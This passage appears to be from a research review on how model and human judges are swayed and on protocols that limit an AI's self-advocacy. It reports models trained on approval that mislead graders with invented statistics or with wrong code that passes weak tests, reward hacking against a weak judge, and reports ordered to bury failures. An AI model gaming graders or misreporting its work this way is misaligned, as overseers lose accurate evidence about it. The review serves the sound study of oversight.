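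A judge might reject a proposal because the previous one was better, or because it had just accepted one and was avoiding a streak. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) edited batches partway through the judge's answer and found evidence that both the other items and the earlier verdicts affect its decisions. Replacing the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%.

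Xie and Alanwar also measured how often a model's verdict on an item changes when the item is judged in a different batch. Five small open models graded 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Regrouping the items changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers, compared with at most 8.4% when the researchers only renamed the items or reworded the instructions. With four larger models, regrouping changed 6% to 15% of decisions. Most of the effect came from the item's position and the order of the other items, and less came from which items shared the batch. Reviews with star ratings were much easier to judge, and only 3% to 4% of those decisions changed.

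These changes barely showed up in standard accuracy tests because they went in both directions. A developer could therefore validate a batched judge against human labels and never notice that many of its verdicts depended on the order of items in the batch.

### What averaging over orders can fix

According to Li and Ding, shuffling the items many times and averaging the verdicts is usually good enough to find the best one. A Williams square can make the comparison slightly more precise without requiring more verdicts. In this set of orders, every item appears equally often in each position and equally often directly after each of the others. For four items, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form such a square. In simulations with six items and Claude's coefficients, the square raised the chance of picking the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points over random shuffling. It gave no gain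 with Gemini's coefficients, and the benefit shrinks as the number of items grows.

Comparing two groups of items is harder. Suppose every item in one group has log-odds of acceptance of −0.5, while half the items in the other group have log-odds of 1 and half have −2. Both groups average −0.5, but the judge accepts 38% of the first group and 43% of the second. Li and Ding call this a bias, and collecting more verdicts doesn't remove it. In a similar simulation, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them in 18% of trials with 30 batches and 55% with 150. Li and Ding recommend shuffling the items, fitting the statistical model and comparing the groups' average θ.

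Whether the difference is false depends on the question. A customer who cares how many outputs are acceptable should prefer the group with 43%. The average θ is better for comparing typical quality without giving extra weight to a wider spread.

Li and Ding also applied both methods to real data. The same three judges assessed links between statistical terms that two competing methods had found. An earlier human assessment had favoured one of the competing methods.

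| Judge | Comparing acceptance rates | Comparing average θ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with the human assessment | Agrees |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inconclusive | Agrees |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Contradicts it | Inconclusive |

The human assessment is not an independent standard, because it comes from the paper in which Li and others introduced the favoured method.

Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time, which avoids the problem. Storing the shared instructions between calls removes most of the extra cost. Voting over several orders of the same batch is less effective, since 52% to 60% of the disagreements between two groupings remained after nine orders. Unkelbach and Memmert similarly advise human judges to try to treat each performance as separate from the series. A model can do this more completely because a new prompt can leave out all the earlier items.

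### Two answers in both orders

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case in which swapping the order of two answers changes which one the judge prefers. Detecting a flip normally takes two evaluations, one in each order.

The direction of the bias varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first to GPT-4o-mini won a majority of votes on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when the same model's result depended on the order, it chose whichever answer came second in both orders in 83% of comparisons, and whichever came first in 8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second in 794 such comparisons and the first in one. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction measured on one task will work on another.

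A judge may pick a different winner when the order of two answers is swapped, either because it has a position bias or because it is inconsistent. If it ignores position and prefers answer A with probability r each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2r(1 − r), which is never more than 50%. If it ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, it chooses different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than 50%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 55.4% of swapped pairs produced different winners, so inconsistency alone can't explain the result. A rate below 50% could come from either cause.

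*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the position effect by adding a term for it to the usual model of pairwise comparisons. The log-odds that A wins are γx + b when A comes first and γx − b when A comes second, where x is how much better A is than B, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and b is its preference for the first position. Half the difference between the two log-odds is b, and their average is γx.

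For example, suppose A wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so b is 1.30 and γx is 0.90. Without the position effect, A would win 71% of the time. Averaging the two win rates, as is common, gives only 65%. Averaging stops the order from favouring either answer, but it understates the judge's ability to tell them apart.

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders multiplies its apparent sensitivity by 1 − D², where D is the difference between its chances of choosing the first and the second of two equally good answers. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a D of 0.8 and appears to have only 36% of its true sensitivity. A developer who drops the least sensitive judges from a panel might therefore drop one whose bias could have been corrected. Liu and colleagues reanalysed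 65,208 judgments and found that the correction changed which three judges ranked lowest on three of four datasets. In a ranking of six older chatbots, it also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1, which matched the human votes.

### When the candidate chooses the order

So far the organiser or evaluator has mostly set the order, and a random draw at least gives every candidate the same chance of a good place. A candidate that can choose its place may use the order effect to advocate for itself. Gymnastics coaches do this when they save their best performer for last, but the best place depends on the judge. In Li and Ding's simulation with Claude's coefficients, an item would do best by going first.

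Candidates may not know which order helps them. Haar recalls taking several oral exams with two friends, and the teachers let them decide who went first. They couldn't agree whether the others would look better or worse after the strongest student, so they tried both orders, with mixed results.

An AI system usually controls the order of its own report. It can open with its best result and mention a failed test near the end, without saying anything false or leaving anything out. There is little direct evidence about how much this helps. In all the experiments on model judges described here, the experimenters chose the order, and in most of them they were ordering separate candidates, each with its own verdict or rank. A report receives a single verdict, so an advantage for the first or last candidate may not apply to the first or last paragraph.

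A related result makes it plausible that the order of a candidate's evidence affects its scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored texts on several criteria at once, and the researchers varied only the order of the criteria in the prompt. This significantly changed the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. But the evaluator writes these criteria, and reordering them is not the same as reordering the candidate's evidence.

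An evaluator could test whether an agent gains from the order of its findings by shuffling the findings in finished reports and leaving every sentence unchanged. The agent would be gaining if its original order scored higher on average than the shuffled ones, by more than the judge's scores vary between readings of the same report.

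## How AI advocacy affects human evaluators

Developers usually check a model judge against human verdicts, so a weakness that people share with models would be easy to miss. *Jagged Judges* had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether people resist pressure better than models do. In other studies, people graded an AI system's work and researchers counted their mistakes. Many persuasion experiments also show that an AI can change people's minds, but they don't measure how often a grader passes bad work.

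### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known grading experiment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains one model to predict people's ratings of another model's answers, then trains the answering model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain errors, the predicted ratings probably won't penalize those errors either, so the answering model can raise its score without getting more answers right.

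In a reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The table gives percentages. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

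| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors before | Errors after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. The evaluators had not become lazier, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

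The trained reading model defended wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations, and it kept to one line of argument. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Evaluators checking programs typically wrote a few simple tests, and the trained coding model's wrong programs could pass all of them. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests. This is closer to gaming a test than to self-advocacy, since the programs came with no argument in their favour.

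### What the training left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the original paper's reading experiment and found that it drastically shortened the stories used in training. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

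They then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version, giving both models the full story and using a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing information alone may therefore not be enough to produce the effect.

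Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long articles either. The critics reply that the original paper doesn't mention this choice. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

The critique provides little evidence about the evaluators, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and the original evaluators had the passage. Those evaluators still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers after the training. The critique also weakens the programming result less, since the training shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, the training's limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

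*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later gave some support to the idea that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating. On one benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Confirming the result of Wen and colleagues would require evidence that evaluators graded worse, not just that they were more satisfied.

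### Checking code that an AI wrote

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing people with the work held fixed. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The researchers showed 86 programmers short functions with assertions that language models had written, and asked whether each assertion was correct. The same assertion could appear alone, with an accurate comment explaining it, or with a comment that was too strict, too loose or wrong.

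The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments did not improve their accuracy overall. Poor comments cut the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with accurate ones, which would lower a programmer's accuracy from 65% to 52%, for example. Poor comments also made programmers more confident than they were with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

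This doesn't show that a poor comment is worse for accuracy than no comment. The comments also misdescribed the assertions without praising them, so they resemble a careless report more than a boastful one. Still, programmers who read them became more confident but not more accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that 34 participants trusted an AI reviewer more when it explained more. The experiment did not vary whether the reviewer was right, so it does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

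In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed. The table shows where the 43 failures occurred.

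| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In most of the failures, the participant never ran a test that would reveal the defect. By contrast, when an expert's note misled Opus 4.7, the model usually found the right evidence but then disregarded it.

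Participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment did not vary what the agent said about its code, so it does not show how much the agent's account contributed to the missed defects.

### Why people stop checking

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the defect. In interviews, several described relying on the automatic checks or asking the agent to handle unusual cases. Khullar and colleagues found that models can be lenient towards bad code they have just written, so asking an agent to check its own code is a weak safeguard.

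Reliance on automation can also return quickly after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a successful task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. Making an agent's work easier to follow may not solve the problem. In a study with 12 participants, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people find errors faster, but those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

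It can be reasonable not to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a brief with nine financial figures. Each figure takes three minutes to look up, and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Checking them all takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. A reviewer who believes that the author makes errors in 3% of briefs would sensibly skip the full check. But if the true rate is 20%, skipping it wastes two hours on average.

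A false claim about past accuracy can therefore protect other false claims by discouraging the check that would expose them. In the paper's test, a model reviewer that received the 3% figure looked up about seven fewer figures, and the rate of undetected errors rose by 17.5 percentage points, even though the reviewer had been instructed to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the test isn't direct evidence about people, but they face the same trade-off.

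Research reports take longer to check. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave expert reviewers one hour to look for errors in a deliberately corrupted paper that an agent had written. For a separate automated test, the researchers drew 50 claims from each report. A reviewer checking that many claims in an hour would have 72 seconds for each.

A reviewer could also do a quick check by searching an agent's files for a reported number, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers. To catch the error, the reviewer has to find out which run produced the number. Errors left for users to discover take time to resolve. Each disputed claim that Yang and colleagues traced took an average of 12.7 minutes of further agent time, and users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these sessions, compared with 18% in others.

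### Arguing for a ranking assigned in advance

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) measured persuasion more directly. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The stocks were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that no ranking was clearly correct. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and told it to defend that ranking as its own judgment.

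For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income or values. It also matched its tone to the personality of a separately chosen half of the participants. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same. Of those who received tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Matching the tone had a smaller effect (53.3% against 40.8%), which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

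The AI argued for a ranking in every conversation, so no comparison group showed what people would have done without advocacy. The way the researchers assigned the rankings partly makes up for this. They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each stock moves, which gives 0, 2 or 4 for three stocks. Two rankings chosen at random are 2.67 apart on average. If participants had changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI's ranking, their average distance from it would have stayed close to 2.67. Instead, it fell from 2.65 to about 1.4, so the AI nearly halved the distance. The screen showed the AI's ranking beside the participant's own, so some of this movement may have come from seeing the ranking rather than from the arguments.

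Tailored arguments did not detectably change how participants rated the AI's correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, the quality of its responses, or their willingness to use it again. Participants did report feeling more influenced. The study could have missed a small rise in trust, because its sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more. Still, the result suggests that surveying graders' trust would be a poor way to find out whether a system is influencing them.

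There was no correct ranking, so none of the changed rankings counts as an error. Also, no one argued for the other rankings, as an opponent would in a debate.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability that had right answers, then discussed five of them with an advisor. Some had an AI advisor that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the accurate advisor persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the accurate advisor persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

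The questions were so hard that people got only 47% right in a preliminary test with two options to choose from, so they had little knowledge to help them resist. A programmer reviewing familiar code may do better. However, graders often get no feedback either, and in the disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, people also needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough.

Participants were more willing to follow AI advisors (83%) than human ones (65%). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, persuasive remarks, some of them flattering, slightly lowered GPT-4o's scores on average.

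### Polish, length and confident wording

Readers tend to like text that a language model has edited. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred the edited version of a research abstract, compared with 27–28% each for the human original and a fully generated version. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found a similar preference for improved scientific texts, mainly because raters found them clearer and more exciting, but the raters disagreed about which versions seemed more trustworthy.

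Readers can reasonably prefer clear text, but they make a mistake when they take clarity as a sign that the work is right. This shortcut may once have been useful, if careful writers also tended to check their facts. But a language model can explain a wrong result as clearly as a right one, and the trained reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment did roughly this.

Wen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. None of the experiments on people described here rewrote only the agent's account of a finished run to sound more confident, as *Gaming the Judge* did with model judges.

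*Polyrating* (2024) estimated how features of an answer affect the chess-style rating of the model that wrote it, with both human and model judges. Length added 41 points with human judges and 48 with model judges. Readability added 11 points with human judges but subtracted 4 with model judges. Formality subtracted 15 points with human judges and had a smaller effect with model judges. Position had a much larger effect on model judges, about 38 points. These are associations in votes, and a longer answer may sometimes deserve to win.

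*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that all seven of its model judges treated response length differently from the human voters on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues (2024), cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model judges. Of these cues, fake references are the closest to self-advocacy.

These comparisons don't show that people are generally harder to influence. They leave out the cues that influenced model judges most, such as fabricated progress and a false consensus among reviewers. The false positive rates of the human evaluators described here, roughly 30–70%, overlap with those of many model judges, but the tasks differ too much to rank people against models.

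People may do better when they have the time and tools to inspect the work. In the Center for AI Safety's evaluation of freelance projects, human evaluators accepted far fewer of the newer models' projects than the agentic judge did. But the evaluation used the human verdicts as the standard, so the comparison can't reveal the humans' mistakes.

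## Evaluation protocols that limit lobbying

An evaluator can decide when the judge reads a candidate's arguments for itself and what the judge has to check first, though it can't stop the candidate from making them. The table lists the steps of a protocol in the order they are carried out. None of the studies described here tested all the steps together, so the last column gives the source of the evidence for each one.

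| Step | Influence it limits | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria and the judge's settings | Redefining the task | Sport, and an audit of medical AI |
| Keep complete logs | Overclaiming, omission | AI systems |
| Let the judge choose what to inspect | Selective disclosure | Theory, with some AI systems built this way |
| Remove names | Reputation, self-preference | AI experiments on labels |
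| Score the work before reading the account | Confident wording, invented progress | AI experiments on hiding the account; the two-stage order is an inference |
| Match claims to recorded actions | Overclaiming | AI systems |
| Trim the panel's scores | One extreme judge | Sport |
| Publish and monitor judges' scores | Lasting favouritism | Sport |
| Add an independent critic | One-sided argument | AI systems and people |
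| Restrict appeals | Persuasion without evidence | Inference from AI experiments |
| Penalise false claims | Overclaiming | Theory |
| Train models to confess | Concealment | AI systems, on a small scale |
| Audit unflagged cases blind | Whatever the other steps miss | A proposal, supported by radiology |

### Before judging

An agent that has failed at its task may argue that the task was really something else. This is less likely to work if the evaluator wrote down the criteria before seeing any results.

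Figure skating offers some support for fixed criteria. After a vote-trading scandal in 2002, the sport moved to a system that combines points set by formula with marks from judges. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that a compatriot on the panel raised a skater's marks for execution and composition but had no detectable effect on the formula-based points or on deductions for obvious faults such as falls. But fixed criteria protected only the part of the score they covered. The advantage in total scores from having a compatriot on the panel was slightly larger, relative to the differences between skaters, than under the old system.

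The judge's settings also need to be locked before testing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes locking the model version, instructions and rubric. It cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write up medical appointments. Changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A developer who can reword the instruction after seeing the scores can therefore change the verdict without improving the work.

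Fixed criteria don't cover cases their author did not foresee. Under such criteria, Claude Opus 4.5 would fail for using the airline loophole that served its customer better. A medical note that leaves out when to seek emergency help would pass if the rubric had no item on follow-up care. Evaluators can record such cases and revise the criteria for every candidate in the next round.

The logs should include records that the candidate did not write. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, collects three: the full history of the run, the requests that outside services actually received, and a snapshot of the files and other results at the end. If an agent says it sent an email, the mail service's log shows whether a request arrived. The benchmark also adds its grading scripts only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read or alter them.

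*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) argues that a finished paper can hide faults in how an AI system did the research, and recommends that developers release the logs and code. Complete logs take up storage, raise privacy concerns and, above all, take time to read, since the log of a long run can be far longer than the final report.

Even a judge with all the evidence in its logs can be misled by selective disclosure if it looks only where the candidate's report directs it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a judge that receives a numbered recording of an agent's run and tools for searching it. The recording contains the full text of every screen, including parts the agent never mentioned, and the judge must cite the steps that support each finding.

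*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that follow a fixed list of checks, judges that plan their checks after reading the task, and judges that revise the plan in response to what they find. A fixed list takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but a candidate that learns the list can prepare for it. A judge that revises its plan can investigate a suspicious result, but the resources it needs are harder to predict. When a judge can check only one item, it is sometimes better in theory to let the candidate choose the item, provided the judge applies a stricter standard.

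### During judging

The evaluator can replace the names of models and developers with codes, including in filenames, before the judge sees the work. This takes little effort and prevents a candidate from benefiting from a false label. The evaluator should do it for every candidate or for none, because in one of the peer-review experiments, naming any author lowered the rejection rate.

Popov's experiment with unlabelled texts showed that removing names does not remove self-preference. The evaluator should therefore also choose a judge from a different model family, although models from different families can share mistakes.

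The judge should then score the work without the candidate's account of it. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) shows why, using agents that generate video. A judge might have to decide, for example, whether a woman in a clip drinks from a mug. When three open-weight judges also received the agent's account of its work, they accepted 78–90% of the clips in which the event was visibly missing. They also rejected correct clips when the account contradicted what the clip showed. The strongest closed models did not make this mistake, but many evaluators use cheaper judges.

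The paper addresses this by showing the judge only the evidence that can establish each requirement, which for the mug is the video. This brought the measured pass rate back to the true rate, and the developers could still use the log to find out what had gone wrong.

Hiding the account works less well when the work is hard to interpret without it, and in *Gaming the Judge*, hiding it made judges miss more real successes. A two-stage procedure might avoid this loss. The judge records a first score from the work alone, then reads the account and may change the score only by citing something in the work or the log. The experiments support withholding the account, but it is an inference that a judge can read it afterwards without giving it too much weight. The first score may also anchor the judge and make it too slow to accept a good explanation.

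Staging also lets evaluators measure how much candidates gain from their accounts, by averaging the change between the two scores. A sample of cases with known answers would show how much of that gain is deserved.

In the second stage, the judge matches each claim in the account to a recorded action. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) labels each claim with a type of evidence and where to find it. In its example of an assistant helping with a household budget, software checks the claim that the savings goal is $20,000 against the stored value. A separate model checks each claim that needs interpretation, and it sees only that claim and the passage cited for it. The system rejects a claim that the agent emailed a report, because it cannot retrieve the cited source.

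*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) takes a similar approach to command-line tasks, turning claims into checks and running them. On 445 agent runs, it agreed with the benchmark's official results more often than the strongest model judge it was compared with. It also found that the benchmark had wrongly rewarded a program that broke the task's stated acceptance condition, and it produced a test that anyone could run to see the failure. The system uses a language model in six roles, so it probably costs several times as much as asking one model for a score.

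Checking the claims in an account does not reveal what the account omits. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs in which the judges did barely better than chance at distinguishing an intact medical note from the same note with a fact removed. Instructing the judges to check completeness did not help. They improved when they went through the facts in the transcript one at a time and looked for each in the note. A judge therefore has to check the account's claims against the record and also look for the record's facts in the account.

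A judge has to check the evidence itself and accept what it finds. Instructions written by Brown and colleagues tell a judge to list every requirement, match each to something it has observed, and rerun the tests instead of believing a report that they passed. In their main experiment, judges often gathered the right evidence but then deferred to an expert's false note. A stricter rule would use software to settle factual points, such as whether a file was opened, so that the judge can't overrule the log.

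### What a panel can correct

Evaluators often give a panel the questions they can't answer factually from a log. In many sports, officials drop the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. This practice, called trimming, limits one extreme judge's effect on the result, but it may also change how judges score.

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analyses 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks and judges score each run out of 100. All five judges' scores counted until the 2018/19 season, when the sport began using six or seven judges and dropping the highest and lowest scores. The analysis includes the dropped scores. Without trimming, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did for the same run, a statistically significant difference. With trimming, the gap was 0.125 points, which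 could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

Trimming might encourage honest scoring because the published results mark the dropped scores, and judges may not want theirs marked often. But a dishonest judge still has a reason to exaggerate. If the panel drops that judge's very high score, the second-highest score, which might otherwise have been dropped, stays in the average.

The evidence that trimming caused the reduction is weaker than the two results suggest. The fall of 0.24 points was not statistically significant. Larger panels would also shrink the measured gap, although the researchers calculate that this could explain at most a 20% reduction, and they observed 66%. A year after the rule change, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for scores that were far apart. In women's events, judges still gave their compatriots the panel's highest score 21.2% of the time after the rule change,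 when 16.7% would be fair.

A panel of five shows what trimming cannot fix. The honest scores are 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84.

| What happens | Scores | Ordinary average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80, 81, 82, 83, 84 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| One judge raises an 80 to 90 | 81, 82, 83, 84, 90 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| One judge raises an 82 to 84 | 80, 81, 83, 84, 84 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| Two judges raise an 80 and an 81 to 90 | 82, 83, 84, 90, 90 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
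| All five add three points | 83, 84, 85, 86, 87 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

Trimming halves the effect of one extreme score. It slightly increases the effect of a modest exaggeration, because the biased score stays in an average of three instead of five. It does almost nothing against two judges acting together, and nothing when every judge makes the same error. Shared error is the most likely problem with model judges, because the whole panel reads any false claim in a report.

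Adding judges does not reliably help either. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of medical advice for children in which panels of models agreed with doctors no better than the best single model did. The models also agreed with one another more than with the doctors.

### Anonymous judges and monitored judges

An evaluator can hide a judge's identity as well as a candidate's. After a French judge said in 2002 that her federation had pressured her to support a Russian pair, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge gave which score. A judge who had agreed to trade votes could then break the agreement without the other side finding out. But journalists and researchers could no longer see which judges favoured which skaters.

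Zitzewitz compared skaters' scores with and without a compatriot on the panel, which he could do without knowing who gave each score. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew by about 20% after judges became anonymous. This increase was not statistically significant, but the average panel had also grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have reduced each judge's influence. Anonymity therefore doesn't seem to have achieved its purpose.

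The sport also began dropping some judges' scores at random, to make results harder for a group to fix. At the 2006 World Championships, the random selection decided which pair won silver and which won bronze. Model judges face no pressure from a federation, so there is little reason to hide their scores. An evaluator can keep the judges from seeing one another's verdicts during the evaluation and publish all the verdicts afterwards.

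Gymnastics instead uses published scores to monitor its judges. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, describe a program that compares each mark with the panel's median. Judges agree more closely about excellent routines than about poor ones, so the program divides each judge's error by the typical error for a routine of that quality:

m = (s − c) / σ(c),

where s is the judge's mark, c is the median and σ(c) is the typical error. A judge's overall score M is the square root of the average of m². A perfect judge scores 0 and a typical one about 1.

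The program flags a mark that is more than 2σ(c)M from the median, so it holds precise judges to a stricter standard. If the typical error σ(c) is 0.2 points, an error of 0.4 triggers a flag for a judge with an M of 0.8 but not for one with an M of 1.5. The program flags about 5% of marks. A flag is a reason to watch the video again, not proof of cheating, because the judge may have made an honest mistake or may be right when the others are wrong.

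Mercier and Heiniger also tested the sport's "reference judges", whom officials hand-pick and whose marks can count for more. The reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary judges, and in some disciplines they were worse.

An evaluator could monitor model judges in the same way, but the median is a poor standard if most of the panel has the same bias. The only judge to resist a false claim would then look like the bad one. Cases with known answers would be a safer standard, and model judges can score them as often as the evaluator likes.

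### Opposing advocates

In the settings discussed so far, only the candidate argues its case. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a single answer.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges find the right answer when the advocates had a text that the judges could not see. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), they also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested tasks in which the judge had the same information as the advocates, and found that debate helped less, and less consistently. Part of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from letting the judge see more evidence.

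Consultancy was also an unusually harsh comparison. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. An AI system reporting on its own work usually defends an answer it chose, and it may be right more than half the time.

Two newer experiments tested people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life.

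| Topic | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The second experiment provides weaker evidence than the COVID-19 result, which was a ten-point difference across many more judgments. People guessing between two answers are right half the time, so about half of the debate group's 16-point gain could come from people who gave up a wrong belief and guessed. The reported percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

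Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defend its own answer, which is close to ordinary self-advocacy. In some versions, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts and lowered its false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no difference.

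The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the researchers reviewed a set of the judge's correct verdicts. When the judge heard only from the candidate, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of them. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, as the judge began summarising the disagreement instead of investigating it. The evidence comes from only five pairings, so both conditions remain hypotheses, but an evaluator can test for them before relying on a critic.

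A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Letting the two sides rebut each other left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings, so the evaluator can skip the rebuttals.

A critic can also protect a judge that provides rewards during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

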